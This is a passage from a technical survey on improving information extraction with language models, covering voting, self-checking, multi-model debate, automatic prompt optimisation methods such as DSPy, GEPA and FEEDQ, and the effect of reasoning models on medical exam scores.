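Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested voting with Llama 3 8B, which extracted three fields from 500 reports about heart surgery patients. Accuracy stayed at 0.94 for the heart's pumping capacity, but rose from 0.85 to 0.89 for the severity of one valve problem and from 0.70 to 0.74 for another. Voting helped more when the program could leave a question unanswered. On multiplication problems with 50 runs each, voting did not make the model more accurate, but the share of the given answers that were right rose from 0.61 to 0.88 as the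 program required more agreement among the runs.

Voting across different models has the same weakness. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, ran eight models on biomedical texts and compared several voting rules. These scores cover four collections of 500 documents each and ignore differences in case, spacing and punctuation:

| Rule for keeping an item | Calls per document | Precision | Recall | F1 |
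|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 found it | 1 | 0.788 | 0.812 | 0.800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 found it | 1 | 0.827 | 0.629 | 0.715 |
| either of these two found it | 2 | 0.763 | 0.854 | 0.806 |
| at least 2 of 8 models found it | 8 | 0.711 | 0.753 | 0.731 |
| at least 4 of 8 found it | 8 | 0.805 | 0.428 | 0.559 |
| all 8 found it | 8 | 0.940 | 0.115 | 0.205 |

The best voting rule beat a single call to GPT-5.5 by 0.6 points. Six of the eight models scored only 0.41 to 0.53 alone, and a rule that gives every model an equal vote throws out much of what the two strong models found. Even when all eight models agreed, 90 of their 1,496 items were wrong. Cao and colleagues attribute such errors to boundaries, types and annotation conventions, which all eight models can misjudge in the same way.

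A small classifier, trained on which models had found an item and on features of the item such as its length, got more from the same eight calls. At about 94% precision, it recovered 52% of the true entities in the test documents, while the unanimous rule recovered 12% at 95%. The classifier needs labelled documents, and its precision thresholds transferred poorly to collections it was not trained on.

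Voting over repeated runs of one model helps least when the runs barely differ. Zhang and Colavizza (2025), in *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models*, ran DeepSeek-V3 three times at temperature zero on historical newspapers and commentaries in five languages. Voting over the three runs raised strict F1 by 0.2 points on average. Adding one random worked example to the prompt had raised it by 12 points, from 0.434 to 0.554, without any extra model calls.

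*LELA* (2026) tests voting on entity linking, the task of matching a mention to its entry in a database. The gain levelled off at three samples. With ten samples, the models chose the same entry all ten times in about 60% of cases.

Voting helps more when the systems are about equally strong and make different mistakes. *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) combined two language models, each with two prompts, and two fine-tuned encoder models to classify unexpected masses in radiology reports. The vote reached a macro-F1 of 0.902, higher than any single system, and F1 on the masses that needed follow-up rose by more than 0.10. The ensemble needed four language model calls per report and enough labelled reports to train the encoders. On a Portuguese collection with simple entity types, the best ensemble in *Local LLM Ensembles for Zero-shot Portuguese Named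 Entity Recognition* (2025) did worse than a single model.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

A second call can also show the model its first answer and ask for corrections. *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (2023) splits this into separate steps. In one illustration, the first call finds *hypertension* but misses *right adrenal mass*. An omission call adds the mass and, wrongly, *liver fibrosis*. An evidence call then quotes the passage that supports each item, and a last call removes items without support. Short notes need four calls. Notes over 2,000 characters need at least eight, because the omission step runs at least five times.

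The zeolite study by Rathore and colleagues included a simpler version with two calls. The second prompt asked the model to look for invented items, check the triggers, match the roles to the event type and confirm that each extracted text appeared word for word in the sentence. Average F1 on argument roles, such as material or temperature, rose from 66.1 to 68.5 across the six models. Event type scores improved for three models and fell for the other three.

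Self-checking did little to correct trigger words, where the models had copied whole phrases but the annotators wanted single words. Checking their own triggers raised five models' scores by an average of 1.7 points, and one of the five got worse. Two or three worked examples had raised the same models' scores by 6 to 55 points in one call. A model that hasn't learned the annotators' convention will approve its own mistake because it has no basis for rejecting the longer phrase.

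Self-checking works better when the sentence itself contains the evidence. In *SMADE-IE*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) cite a sentence about an "interview with Blender", a music magazine. The first call labelled *Blender* a work of art. The second call, given the sentence and the label, changed it to an organisation, since people give interviews to organisations. In their tests, this verification call added 0.8 points of strict F1 on entities in scientific texts and 1.0 on relations. It added 5.0 and 3.1 points on two tests that scored entities and relations jointly.

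A few lines of code can confirm without a model that every extracted span occurs in the note, that every label is on the list and that a dose contains a number. A model call is worth making when the check requires reading, such as whether the patient has the asthma mentioned in a note or the note rules it out.

### Correcting another model's draft

If a model would miss its own mistakes when checking its work, a different model can make the first prediction. *Enhancing Generative Information Extraction with Two-step Validation* (Hsu, Abou Baker and Handmann, July 2026) tested this on 426 product descriptions from Amazon and 512 from another e-commerce collection. One annotator had marked six kinds of attribute: size, weight, product number, component, material and manufacturer. A fine-tuned encoder model made the first prediction, and an open language model was given the text and the prediction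 to correct.

They compared this with plain extraction and with a control in which the language model "corrected" an empty form. The table gives F1 out of 100, using a RoBERTa encoder trained on the same collection:

| Language model | Amazon: plain extraction | Amazon: empty draft | Amazon: encoder draft | E-commerce: plain extraction | E-commerce: empty draft | E-commerce: encoder draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
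| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1 | 53.2 | 46.5 | 30.3 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.2 | 52.1 | 55.2 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.5 | 50.7 | 39.1 | 30.5 | 33.1 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 58.9 | 61.5 | 35.8 | 38.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 66.5 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 44.6 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.0 | 66.5 | 72.6 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 46.5 |

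The three largest models gained 2 to 8 points on both collections. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B lost about 7 points on Amazon, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to the longer prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon, a control with an empty draft still produced 4.7 of the 7.3 points gained, so that part came from rewording the task, not from the encoder.

The draft helped most with components and manufacturers, which product texts mention in passing, while plain extraction was mostly better for sizes and weights. Hsu and colleagues therefore send only components, materials and manufacturers through the correction step in their demonstration program. The method uses one language model call, like plain extraction, and the encoder adds little computation. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled data from the same collection, since an encoder trained on the other collection helped less and sometimes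 not at all. The gains are measured against the language model alone, so they don't show how much the method improved on the encoder.

### One type at a time

Another way to use multiple calls is to ask for one entity type per prompt, such as drugs in the first and problems in the next. Each prompt is shorter and can define its type fully. In experiments by Huang and colleagues with GPT-3.5, this raised F1, with credit for overlapping spans, from 65.2 to 77.3 on news text with three entity types.

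With 18 types, on the OntoNotes collection, it failed badly. The table shows strict F1 for 200 sentences:

| Model | All types in one prompt | One prompt per type | Debate among all types | SMADE-IE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43.1 | 25.7 | 37.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.8 | 21.0 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.4 | 23.7 | 63.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 24.6 | 60.9 | 69.7 |

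An average sentence in this set contains one of the 18 types, so the other 17 prompts are for types that aren't there. On each of those prompts, the model may invent an entity or give a second label to one that already has the right label, and this problem persisted with stronger models.

Splitting an extraction into stages has similar problems. Khalighinejad and colleagues compared one prompt for whole records with a pipeline that first found the entities and then asked a yes-or-no question about each combination. A paper with two polymers, three fillers and four concentrations would need 24 questions. The single prompt was more accurate and cheaper. Rathore and colleagues made a separate follow-up call for each event in a sentence. This raised F1 on argument roles by 1.7 points on average, but F1 on event types, which now came from a shorter first prompt, fell by 2.0.

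### Debate between copies of a model

When separate prompts produce conflicting labels, copies of the model can debate which label is right. In the earlier debate system that Huang and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, each copy handles one type, and the two copies most confident in their labels debate. This takes a lot of computation and can't succeed when no copy proposes the right label. The correct type was not among the candidates in 3,100 of the 4,766 debates they counted.

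SMADE-IE, published in June 2026, tries to use fewer copies of the model. A first call, the router, reads the sentence, lists the types that seem to be present and rates the difficulty as low, medium or high. Easy sentences then get one extraction call and one verification call, for a total of three. For the others, the system makes one call per listed type and one more to look for types the router left out.

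If an entity ends up with several types, each copy writes a structured argument that quotes evidence from the sentence and explains why it fits the type. A small separate model scores how well the sentence supports each argument, and the two highest-scoring arguments go on to a debate. Each side attacks the other's evidence and reasoning for up to three rounds, and the scores change after each attack. The debate stops early once the scores settle or one side is clearly ahead.

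In one case the entity was *Panoramio*, a photo-sharing website. The router missed the type "media", and the copy responsible for organisations labelled the name an organisation. The extra call proposed "media", which won after two rounds on the strength of words such as "website" and matched the reference label. That one sentence took about eleven calls, counting the router, extraction, arguments and attacks.

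Huang and colleagues tested the system on samples of 200 to 446 texts from nine collections of news, encyclopedia, scientific and other text. With GPT-3.5, the average F1 for entities, counting overlaps, rose from 42.7 with a single prompt to 57.3 with the system. For relations it rose from 18.5 to 22.4, which is still too low for most people to use the output.

Token use depended on how many types the router could rule out. On news with three types, SMADE-IE used 1,094 tokens per text and the single prompt used 1,078. On one entity collection with ten types, SMADE-IE used 11,514 tokens against 2,163 and gained 10 points. On document-level relations with 32 types, it used 3,240 tokens against the single prompt's 5,460, and 85% fewer than the earlier debate system. It is still slow, averaging 11 to 34 seconds per text.

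Much of the gain comes from the system's general extraction prompt rather than the extra calls. On scientific entities, the single-prompt baseline had a strict F1 of 23.8 and the full system 37.8. The general prompt scored 33.0 without verification, type-by-type calls or debate. Removing the debate from the type-by-type mode lowered the score by 1.8 points on scientific entities, 1.0 on relations, and 2.3 and 5.1 on the two joint tests.

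With newer models, SMADE-IE beat a single prompt on OntoNotes by 4.2 points with Gemini 3 Flash, 13.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 200 sentences contain about 260 entities, so the smallest lead could be due to chance. On SemEval-2010, a relation dataset, SMADE-IE beat the single prompt on strict F1 with all three newer models but trailed it when overlapping answers also counted as correct.

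### Chain of thought: relations and spans

A chain of thought adds no model calls but makes each answer longer. Whether it helps depends on the task. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises a review of more than 100 papers, which found that written reasoning helped most on symbolic or multi-step tasks, while direct answers did about as well in several other settings.

Some relations have to be inferred. In *The rash cleared two days after she stopped metformin*, no word states that the drug caused the rash, so the reader has to work it out. Models may skip this step unless prompted to take it. In pilot experiments for *The Answer Lies Within* (2025), language models asked to judge whether two sentences expressed the same relation compared the words and overlooked the meaning. The paper addressed this with a prompt that had the model summarise each sentence as a short statement,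 find the phrase that expresses the relation, and then compare the two.

Aidynkyzy and colleagues tested a similar method, self-questioning prompting, on hospital records. The model writes questions about the text, answers them and then picks the label. Reasoning can also go into the worked examples, as in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026). People first write out the reasoning for a few seed cases of each relation type. Then, as with Medprompt, a model writes the reasoning for the training cases, and a search picks similar cases for each new text. This takes one model call per training example, then one per new text.

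Copying a span requires no inference, and reasoning can make extraction less accurate. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain Specific Knowledge Graph* (2025) compared Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 100 examples, with reasoning on and off in extracting facts about historical figures from Hunan. Accuracy was lower with reasoning because the model used what it already knew to add properties and relations that the documents didn't contain. Rathore and colleagues saw models over-interpret text even with plain prompts. In a sentence where samples were dispersed "and then stirred", one model extracted *then* as a duration.

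### What an extra call buys

The table lists gains in F1 points over one call to the same model, or over GPT-5.5 alone for pooling. Each study used its own matching rule. Because the tasks differ, only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Method and test | Extra model calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One worked example, historical texts (Zhang and Colavizza) | 0 | 12.0 |
| Vote over three runs, historical texts (Zhang and Colavizza) | 2 | 0.2 |
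| Pooling two strong models, biomedical texts (Cao and colleagues) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Self-check, zeolite argument roles (Rathore and colleagues) | 1 | 2.4 |
| Follow-up calls, zeolite argument roles (Rathore and colleagues) | 1 per event | 1.7 |
| Verification call, scientific entities (Huang and colleagues) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Review with contrastive examples, CrossNER | 1 | 1.1 |
| Three such reviews, CrossNER | 3 | 2.5 |
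| Correcting an encoder's draft, average of seven models (Hsu and colleagues) | 0, plus an encoder | 1.2 and 3.4 |
| One prompt per type, 18 types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Huang and colleagues) | 17 | −42.2 |
| SMADE-IE, 18 types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Huang and colleagues) | 2 or more | 2.9 |

Most successful methods add between 0.1 and 2.5 points per extra call. Changes to the single call can add far more. On OntoNotes, replacing GPT-3.5 with Gemini 3 Flash raised the single-prompt score by 25.6 points, nearly three times what SMADE-IE added to GPT-3.5. Extra calls therefore make most sense after writing down the conventions, adding examples and choosing the strongest affordable model, and mainly for documents where a missed or invented item has serious consequences.

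## Letting a model improve the prompt

Votes, checks and debates use extra model calls on every document. Automatic prompt optimisation instead uses extra calls once, to improve the prompt before extraction starts. It automates what prompt writers do by hand when they look through a model's errors and add a rule for each kind.

### The loop

Suppose a hospital has a one-line prompt and 100 notes with labelled drugs and problems. An optimiser repeats four steps:

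1. A program runs the prompt on some of the notes and scores the answers.
2. The program gives a language model the prompt and the errors, such as *type 2 diabetes* extracted from a sentence about the patient's mother.
3. The model writes a new prompt, perhaps with the rule *Leave out illnesses of relatives*.
4. The program scores the new prompt on other labelled notes and keeps it if it beats the old one.

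The loop ends when the score stops rising or the budget runs out. The training set contains the notes whose extraction errors the model reads, and the validation set contains the notes used to choose which prompt to keep.

The score in step 4 doesn't have to be F1. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), written for researchers who combine the results of many studies, uses a score that also reflects how serious each kind of error is and whether the output is valid. The protocol uses this score only for tuning and requires performance to be reported with ordinary measures on held-out records.

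### DSPy and GEPA

DSPy is an open-source toolkit in which the user describes a task's inputs and outputs and an optimiser builds the prompt. The optimiser in *DSPy* (2023) mainly collects worked examples. It runs the model on training inputs, keeps the runs whose final answer passes the metric, and searches for the combination of those runs that works best in the prompt. Medprompt uses much the same filter to collect its chains of thought.

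*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) added instructions to the search. Its optimiser, MIPRO, has a model write several candidate instructions after reading a summary of the data. A statistical search then tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches and uses the results to predict which combinations are worth testing in full. The model writes all the instructions before the search starts, so the scores don't affect their wording.

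In tests on seven tasks with Llama 3 8B, MIPRO did best on five. Its largest lead over optimising examples alone was 13 points, on a question-answering task whose answer format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date or a place. Accuracy there was 6.0% with the starting prompt, 10.4% with optimised examples, 14.6% with optimised instructions and 23.3% with both. On most of the other tasks, optimised examples beat optimised instructions.

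In one of those tasks the model had to diagnose heart disease from 13 measurements, and the starting prompt gave no criteria. Optimised instructions left accuracy at about 26%, while optimised examples raised it to 79%. MIPRO couldn't work out the criteria from the data, and an annotator's conventions are probably just as hard to infer.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a newer optimiser, relies much more on the model's reading of errors. It runs a prompt on three training cases at a time. A model then reads the outputs, the scores and a written explanation of what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt beats the old one on the same three cases, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

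GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite from those with the top score on at least one validation case, so a prompt that is mediocre overall but handles one awkward kind of note stays in the search. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the prompt with the best average.

The table shows average scores over six tasks. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights by rewarding the better answers in each group of attempts.

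| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| starting prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, DSPy's newer version of MIPRO | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, 24,000 runs per task | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average and beat it on five of the six tasks. GRPO won the sixth, a mathematics competition, by 38.0 to 32.0. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from one task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA's complete searches took 3,936 runs per task on average, about a sixth as many as GRPO used, and most of them were used to score candidate prompts on the validation set.

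The comparison could have been more favourable to reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO often uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs, and their training sets had at most 150 cases. Their result shows that rewriting prompts works better than GRPO when runs are scarce, but it doesn't show whether this holds when runs are plentiful.

None of the six tasks is information extraction. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues, 2025) tested DSPy and two other optimisers on extracting facts such as *(Gabriel Maura, member of, Royal Spanish Academy)*. One of its datasets has 888 types of relation. Optimisation improved the results, mostly when the texts were long or the schema was large.

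The instruction that DSPy wrote for Llama 3.3 70B adds little to the starting prompt. It tells the model to find entities, match them to the allowed relations and return the results in a structured format. It doesn't define where an entity ends or when a relation counts as stated, so the worked examples that DSPy attached probably account for much of the gain.

### Questions written for each document

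DSPy and GEPA produce a single prompt for all documents. Sharif and colleagues optimise the questions the model answers, which can change from one document to the next. Most systems ask one question per role, such as "What adverse drug reaction occurred to the patient?" In one case report, a patient developed four reactions after starting the antidepressant paroxetine. The single question retrieved two of them, and a list of narrower questions retrieved all four.

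Their framework is called List of Questions, and its optimiser is FEEDQ. For each document and role, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, receives the text and the correct answers and writes a set of questions. A separate call rewrites any question that gives an answer away. The model then extracts answers with the help of the questions, a scorer lists the correct, missed and invented answers, and the model revises the questions. FEEDQ runs for up to five rounds and keeps the best set.

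They tested the questions on four clinical datasets: full case reports (CaseReportBench), short drug-safety texts (PHEE), forum posts about opioid use (DiscourseEE) and snippets of case reports (MACCROBAT). Five models did the extraction: Qwen3 4B and 8B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the mean F1 over the five models on the development documents.

| Questions in the prompt | CaseReportBench | PHEE | DiscourseEE | MACCROBAT |
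|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, only the name of the role | 63.3 | 69.3 | 47.4 | 37.9 |
| written by experts, the same for every document | 69.7 | 77.4 | 56.1 | 43.5 |
| written for each document without the answers | 54.6 | 56.0 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| written with the answers in view, one pass | 84.5 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| the same, after FEEDQ's revisions | 87.2 | 88.4 | 69.3 | 76.2 |

The paper's headline result is that the optimised questions beat the experts' questions by 18.6 points on average. But the model that wrote them had seen the correct answers, which nobody has for a new document. The first pass, before any revision, accounts for 13.2 of those points. On CaseReportBench, the same model's questions scored 54.6 when it wrote them without the answers and 84.5 with them.

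The check for leaks doesn't solve this problem, although it seems to be good at catching answers that appear in the wording. It flagged at least one question in 42 to 55% of the rounds, depending on the dataset. When Sharif and colleagues inspected 600 filtered sets by hand, they found only five that it had missed.

A question can still give away a lot without containing the answer. In one PHEE text, a man develops a sleep disorder on fluoxetine, and it persists for 19 months after he stops. The optimised questions ask which sleep disorder he developed and how many months it persisted. They reveal what kind of effect to look for and that the annotators counted its duration as part of the answer. Sharif and colleagues describe the scores with visible answers as an upper bound, and the 18.6 points should be read as one too.

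Without the answers, questions written for each document gave worse results than no questions. The model wrote about five questions per role, and each one prompted the extraction model to find something. On CaseReportBench, recall rose from 77.5 to 85.8, but precision fell from 54.5 to 40.2.

### What is left without the answers

To get questions for new documents, Sharif and colleagues ran FEEDQ on the training documents and used the resulting 12,820 question sets to fine-tune Qwen3 4B and 8B. The two models learned to write questions from the document and the role alone. On the held-out test set, the mean F1 over all datasets and extraction models was:

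| Who wrote the questions | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| experts | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, not fine-tuned | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not fine-tuned | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on all question sets | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on all question sets | 61.3 |
| either Qwen3 model, best of three training mixes | 62.7 |

Fine-tuning made Qwen3 4B a much better question writer, and it overtook the far larger Gemini. But its questions beat the experts' by at most 1.4 points, compared with 18.6 when the answers were visible. Even 1.4 overstates the lead, because the 62.7 score uses whichever of the three mixes scored best on the test set for each dataset and extraction model. With a single mix, the lead is 1.0 points for the smaller extraction model and zero for the larger one.

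The lead also depends on the extraction model. In averages of the published test scores for each model, the 4B writer's best questions beat the experts' by 2 to 3 points with four of the five. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, they trailed by 3 points (66.1 against 69.1). A hospital that already has expert questions and can use a strong model would therefore lose accuracy by switching to the 4B writer's.

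The fine-tuned 4B model generally did better against the experts on datasets with more training data. It beat them by about 5 points on PHEE and MACCROBAT, which each supplied 5,000 question sets. It trailed them slightly on CaseReportBench, which supplied 620, and by nearly 4 points on DiscourseEE, which supplied 2,200. When Sharif and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on only a tenth of the question sets from either of the two smaller datasets, its questions became worse than before training.

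They also tested the fine-tuned models on other kinds of text, with samples of 500. On DocEE, a collection of long documents, the 8B model's F1 rose from 49.2 to 56.7. On GENEVA, which has short sentences, it fell from 58.3 to 52.9. GENEVA's annotators often marked several overlapping phrases for one role, and the untuned model's longer lists of questions found more of them.

### Small models that write their own prompts

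Both of these approaches can involve sending text to an outside model, which many hospitals can't do with patient records. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) had small open models write and test their own prompts on local hardware. They used 1,200 dental notes with 19 types of entity, including medications, gum disease stages and flossing habits, and set aside 200 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

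For each entity type, a model wrote 20 candidate prompts and revised each for up to five rounds. Usually the best three were kept. During extraction, a vote among these prompts decided whether a sentence contained the type, and a program merged the entities each prompt extracted from the sentences that passed. With Qwen2.5 14B, the best of the models, this took 21 hours for the 1,000 notes on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, or more than a minute per note.

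Of 12 models, two were so slow at writing prompts that the researchers stopped them. The other ten had micro-F1 scores from 0.326 to 0.780, with credit for answers at least 80% similar to the reference.

The researchers also switched parts of the prompt-writing process on and off. For Qwen2.5 14B, prompts built from examples alone scored 0.701, and adding a short human-written description of each type raised the score to 0.744. Feeding the model its own errors, the central step of an optimisation loop, raised it to 0.780. But across the six models in this test, error feedback changed F1 by between −4.1 and +3.6 points, averaging about zero. Small models may not be good enough at explaining their own mistakes. The researchers kept error feedback for all later tests because it gave the highest score on the 1,000 test notes, so these notes slightly influenced the design.

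They then trained the models on the same 200 notes in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the annotators' answers. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In each pair, the better answer was the annotators' label and the worse one was the fine-tuned model's mistake. Only models that reached an F1 of 0.6 after the first stage went on to the second. The table shows their micro-F1 on the test notes.

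| Model | Own prompts only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.429 | 0.666 | 0.714 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.020 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered F1 for six of the ten models, typically because it taught them to extract too much. Qwen2.5 14B's recall rose from 0.762 to 0.895, but its precision fell from 0.798 to 0.616. Preference tuning then raised precision to 0.948 and lowered recall to 0.794, still above its original level.

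Gemma 2 9B collapsed at the second stage. Its precision of 0.910 would look like a success on its own, but its recall was 0.010, so it found only about 60 of the 6,013 entities. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the cause was a poor match between the model, the preference pairs and the training settings, which were the same for every model. One plausible mechanism is that many of the rejected answers contained spurious entities, so training against them rewarded shorter answers, the shortest being an empty list.

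### Labelled data and overfitting

All of these methods need labelled cases, even when a model writes all the instructions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 500 training and 500 development examples per task, and Agrawal and colleagues used between 90 and 450 in total. FEEDQ needed the correct answers for all 12,820 document-role pairs. Sharif and colleagues did not test using the same labels as worked examples in the extraction prompt.

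Chuang and colleagues propose choosing a model by its score on its own prompts, which they say needs no labels. That score ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as the test notes did, and it was a better guide than a public leaderboard. But it comes from the 200 labelled notes, so the method only avoids labelling a larger reference set. The score also overstates performance. For Qwen2.5 14B it was 0.884, compared with 0.780 on the test notes.

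Part of that kind of optimism comes from choosing the winner. Suppose 20 prompts are all right 80% of the time, and an optimiser scores each on 50 cases. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

The highest of 20 such scores is on average almost two standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will appear to be about 90% accurate even though it is no better than the others. With 1,000 cases, it would appear to be about 82% accurate. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because prompts scored on the same cases tend to fail on the same ones.

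The dental study shows how badly a small validation set can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B wrote these five prompts for extracting diagnosed medical conditions:

| Prompt | Validation F1 | F1 on a separate part of the 200 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The prompt with the lowest validation score did best afterwards. The second test was harder because it had ten times as many irrelevant sentences for each relevant one. This lowers precision but not recall, so it can't explain why prompt 19's recall fell from 0.84 to 0.05. Chance also played a large part in writing the prompts. When the researchers repeated the whole process three times with Qwen2.5 7B and kept one prompt per type, F1 on the 1,000 test notes was 0.585, 0.657 and 0.534.

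Larger tuning sets reduce overfitting but don't remove it. On a set of logic puzzles, MIPRO raised accuracy by 17.6 points on the 500 training examples and 10.3 on the test examples. On a task of finding documents to check a claim, the gains were 14.5 points in training and 13.7 in testing. Reporting the training gain would have overstated the improvement by 70% on the puzzles and 6% on the document task.

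A prompt can also fit the tuning data well but fail on new documents that differ from it. One of the six GEPA tasks tests whether a model can follow constraints on its output, such as using a word at least three times. The test constraints deliberately differ from the tuning constraints. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on that task from 36.9 to 28.2.

But tuned prompts can also carry over well to new data. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used GEPA to tune prompts on one collection of notes and tested them on a second, where the gain was larger in most cases. Many of the original errors were false alarms, and the tuned prompts told the models to accept normal variations in medical practice, a rule that applies to almost any note. The gains carried over less well for the smallest models, whose prompts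 seem to have become too specialised.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt tuned on one model often helps another, though usually by less. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. The transferred prompts also beat the ones MIPROv2 tuned on GPT-4.1 mini. But half of the 9.0 points came from one question-answering task, and two of the other five tasks gained about 2 points or less.

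The FEEDQ results show the same pattern in extraction. GPT-OSS-120B, which did the extraction during tuning, gained the most from the optimised questions. On average across the four datasets, these questions beat the experts' by 27.8 points with that model and by 14 to 20 points with the other four. All these figures were obtained with the answers visible, so only the differences between models are informative.

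Some of what an optimiser finds is specific to one model's quirks. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that make a prompt worse. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder for the final answer copied instead of filled in. A search for higher scores can pick up equally odd wording that happens to help one model.

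For this reason, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues argue that prompts need reworking whenever the model changes, even to a new version of the same model. With an optimiser, this mostly means rerunning the loop on the same labelled cases. The GEPA searches for GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 for all six tasks, probably far less than relabelling the cases would cost.

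## How reasoning models change the value of prompting

Rerunning an optimiser works well when the new model resembles the old one. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, differed from earlier models because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Chain-of-thought prompts instruct ordinary models to do this, but a reasoning model does it with or without the instruction. Users of o1-preview can't read the reasoning, but they pay the same price per token for it as for the answer.

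Written reasoning added 3.4 points to GPT-4's score, more than any other part of Medprompt. A reasoning model should get most of that gain from a plain question.

### Medprompt and o1-preview

Microsoft researchers tested this in November 2024. For *From Medprompt to o1*, they gave o1-preview sets of medical exam questions with a simple zero-shot prompt and compared its accuracy with that of earlier models:

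| Exam (questions) | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4, Medprompt | o1-preview, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | 84.4 | 90.2 | 96.0 |
| MedMCQA (4,183) | 76.4 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 (275) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| College medicine (173) | 85.6 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Clinical knowledge (265) | 89.1 | 95.8 | 93.6 |

On MedQA, o1-preview made about 51 errors, compared with 125 for GPT-4 with Medprompt. The Japanese exam took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the questions. GPT-4 with Medprompt did better only on the clinical knowledge set, by about six questions, which could be chance.

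Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways too. GPT-4o, which lacks o1-preview's reasoning training, scored 5.5 points higher than the original GPT-4 on MedQA with a zero-shot prompt.

The researchers also tested Medprompt's components on o1-preview. Adding five worked examples significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples were neutral or harmful on average across all the exams. The researchers suggest that several similar questions in the prompt may have confused the model. A more detailed task description helped slightly. Voting over several runs with the answer options shuffled raised the score on every exam, since a reasoning model still reasons differently on each run.

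Prompts could also change how much o1-preview reasoned. One prompt described an emergency and asked for an answer as quickly as possible, while another told the model to take all the time it needed. With the second prompt, the model reasoned more and was generally more accurate.

The cost of running all the MedQA questions rose steeply with accuracy. GPT-4o with a few-shot prompt scored about 88% for $5, GPT-4o with Medprompt about 92% for $50, and o1-preview with a vote over five runs about 96% for $500. Each step added roughly 51 correct answers, which cost about 90 cents each in the first step and $9 each in the second. A single run of o1-preview should cost about a fifth of the $500, and it scored 96.0% in the table, so the other four runs were poor value on this exam. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, since Google researchers had found mislabelled and ambiguous questions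 in MedQA.

### Worked examples in mathematics

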